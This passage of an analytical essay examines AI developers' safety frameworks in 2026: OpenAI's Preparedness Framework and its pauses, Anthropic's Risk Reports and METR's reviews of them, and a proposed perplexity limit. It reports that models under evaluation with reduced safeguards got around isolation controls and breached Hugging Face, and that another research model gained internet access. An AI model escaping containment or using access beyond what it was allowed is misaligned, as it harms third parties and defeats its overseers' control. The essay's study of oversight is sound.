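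Coggins and colleagues concluded that OpenAI requests evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks, giving no priority to 21 of the 24 categories, and requires evaluation of none. They also concluded that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" capability for severe harm and allows its chief executive to release more dangerous ones, especially if other developers have done so.

The third conclusion has the strongest support in the text. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group and its chair, can reject its recommendations, and can decide without consulting it. OpenAI writes that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The chief executive alone can therefore decide that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, even if every expert adviser disagrees. The board may reverse the decision, but the framework does not require the board to approve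 it in advance.

Coggins and colleagues also argue that the board's safety committee lacks independence because Sam Altman, the chief executive, helps lead it. They cite the 2024 announcement of the committee's creation, which was out of date by the time they wrote. OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair and without Altman.

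The conclusion about "medium" models is weaker. OpenAI had never required extra safeguards for models at that level, so the 2025 rewrite did not create the permission to release them without such safeguards. OpenAI had also placed the level below the point at which it expected a meaningful increase in severe harm, so releasing a medium model is different from releasing one that could kill thousands. One can still argue that OpenAI set the line too high.

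The claim that OpenAI demands nothing depends partly on how the study uses the word "demand". One of its arguments is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That is true of any company policy, so by this standard no voluntary framework could demand anything. The study also applies the standard inconsistently. It grades the filibuster clause, which stops advisers from blocking the chief executive, as a refusal, its strongest category, although that clause is in the same file. If a document can stop advisers from doing that, it could presumably also stop the chief executive from ignoring them.

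The catalogue's breadth also makes OpenAI look worse than it should. Its 24 categories include unfair discrimination and environmental damage, which a framework for catastrophes is not meant to cover. The study acknowledges that OpenAI tests for some problems, including bias and false statements, outside the framework.

The study is right that the framework doesn't guarantee safeguards, because the person it is meant to restrain makes the final decision. But it did not compare the 2023 and 2025 versions, so it cannot show that OpenAI loosened its commitments. Leadership also made the final decision under the 2023 version. The study examined only the framework's text, and a rule without a guarantee can still affect what a company does if breaking it would embarrass the company or divide its staff. OpenAI's rule was tested in practice in 2026.

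### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped or restricted work on its models at least five times between July and October 2026. It described these actions in four posts: *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Managing frontier AI risk*.

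| When | What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Staff access to a model trained for long tasks | New kinds of failure that its tests had missed | No |
| Right after the Hugging Face breach | Running of frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The breach | No |
| 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | It could not rule out Critical capability for cyberattacks | Yes, at least in part |
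| By 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run until further notice | The breach, Astra and rapid research progress | Only partly |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Not clearly |

The decision OpenAI announced on 7 August is the best evidence that a capability trigger was still binding. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by" the framework. The company acted before it was certain, as it had with ChatGPT agent a year earlier.

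OpenAI did less than its framework seems to require. When a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new controls. On 18 August, some training and evaluation was continuing, while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold.

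The trigger required OpenAI to respond, but OpenAI decided how much work to stop, and it can defend that decision on the framework's wording. The halt lasts only until the company has "specified" adequate controls, and OpenAI described new controls in the same announcement, so the duty to halt may have ended within a day. A separate clause requires safeguards to be sufficient during development, which could explain why OpenAI stopped the work that did not yet comply. But the framework lists detailed security practices only for High capability and never defined the Critical standard, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the new controls met it.

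On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached Critical capability for cyberattacks, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was already preparing to release Astra with stronger safeguards but had not yet made its planned update to the framework.

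Astra might also have passed the 2023 test of the safeguarded model, but under that rule the public would have had a limit to check the model against after its release. In 2026 OpenAI only had to judge that its safeguards were good enough.

The other pauses were mostly the company's choice. The July pause followed failures that pre-release tests had missed, in a model that could work for long periods. The framework listed "long-range autonomy" only as a research category and deferred the rules for it. After the breach, the framework required OpenAI to review safeguards that weren't working as expected, but not to shut anything down. OpenAI said in August that the response had to go "beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

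OpenAI said its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored, and that its security work had caused great cost and delay to frontier research. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. Any company would probably tighten its security after one of its models broke into another firm, so the incident explains the longer pauses better than any written commitment does.

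### Safety cases before release

The breach also exposed a gap shared by triggers and risk judgments. Most of the rules that developers rewrote in 2025 concern release, but the harm to Hugging Face occurred during an internal evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models had reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full ability to carry out cyberattacks. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, but they got around the controls meant to isolate them. A perfect Safeguards Report on the public version would not have prevented this.

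On 28 September, OpenAI proposed extending safety cases to training. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI called such cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and unexpected behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

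By 18 November OpenAI had gone further, introducing safety cases and requiring a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release. Frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In August the corresponding procedure had given staff 30 minutes to decide whether a serious alert was false before they were expected to pause the activity. The two figures measure different steps, so they don't show how much faster the whole response became.

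These rules are tighter than the 2025 framework in one important way, because they apply before anyone has decided to release a model. They share its main weakness, because OpenAI still has to say how strong a safety case must be and has not published a figure.

Outside examination may matter more than the wording. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work on site in a secure environment, under protocols for talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest, settling disputes and publishing results. They could check the claims inside a Safeguards Report, which readers of the published summary cannot do. But the arrangement is a pilot that OpenAI could choose to stop, and the 2025 framework did not oblige the company to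 give the assessors access.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic made outside checking easier when it replaced its promise to pause with regular, compulsory Risk Reports. The company had to put an estimate of its own risk in writing, and in November 2026 METR, which had access, critiqued that estimate.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the extra speed probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 had understated this acceleration.

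Because Anthropic had described how fast its research was moving, METR could compare that description with the data. A policy with only a trigger would have given METR less to check. If Anthropic had announced only that its models were below the threshold, a reviewer could have agreed or disagreed with that answer. Readers still had to take much of the comparison on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

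On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. A false claim in such a filing can expose a company to lawsuits from investors. The threshold applies if a large acceleration is either observed or expected. Anthropic said it had relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

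This wording can be read as caution or as reluctance. If the threshold had covered only observed effects, as Google DeepMind's first AI research threshold does, Anthropic could have waited for better evidence. Counting expectations meant it accepted the label earlier, but also let it cross the threshold without accepting METR's view of how much Anthropic's current models had already sped things up. METR's figure of about twice the earlier pace is close to the policy's two-years-in-one standard for "highly capable" models, though the comparison is rough because METR measured a particular kind of task against a particular period.

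Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything, because version 3.0 had turned the demanding security standard into a recommendation for the industry. Under the 2025 policy, a comparable finding would have called for protections set in advance, and for a pause if they were not ready. Anthropic chose the training delay of 30 November and its length, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

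Commitments on biological weapons stayed closer to the old approach. Anthropic revised one of its biological thresholds in May 2026, which it was free to do because no law sets them. It still uses the thresholds to sort its models. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with the judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

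Anthropic's new policy was more effective at forcing disclosure than restraint. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on what happens when a report is wrong. METR's correction became public within about three months, but no rule required Anthropic to slow down because of it.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

By the end of 2026 OpenAI was again looking for a numerical threshold at which a developer would stop and check. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change as people became more capable and more confident about safety. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal, reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI wants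 the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model.

As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the suggested yardstick came from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Testers record the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then calculate:

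perplexity = exp(−average of the natural logarithms of those probabilities)

Suppose the passage has two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model were guessing among four equally likely options each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

This would be an unusual capability trigger because, unlike the thresholds in safety frameworks, it would not rest on an account of how harm could follow. Perplexity is closer to the "effective compute" measure that Anthropic's staff used in 2023 to tell when a model needed new tests. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests. Like the 2025 frameworks, the proposal would follow the capability trigger with a judgment about safeguards.

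Two rival companies could agree to stop at a given score on the same hidden text, and an inspector with access to both models could check whether they did. They could hardly agree to stop when risks are no longer "sufficiently" small. An agreement would also address the complaint that a company that pauses alone only falls behind. But OpenAI did not specify the first limit or what a developer would have to show to go beyond it, and the 2025 frameworks also failed to specify what a developer would have to show.

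Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For instance, companies would need to test on text that none of their models had seen in training, and each would have a reason to score slightly worse than it could.

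Kaplan's figures also count against the simplest alternative, a fixed limit on computing power. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is the threshold in California's law. Better training methods had improved models more than extra computing power had, so much of the progress would have happened below a fixed limit.

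Kaplan's most serious objection is that a perplexity limit would encourage more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at writing software or attacking a network without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to the limit could therefore keep improving its models with the same kind of training that OpenAI had paused in August because it wanted stronger safeguards first.
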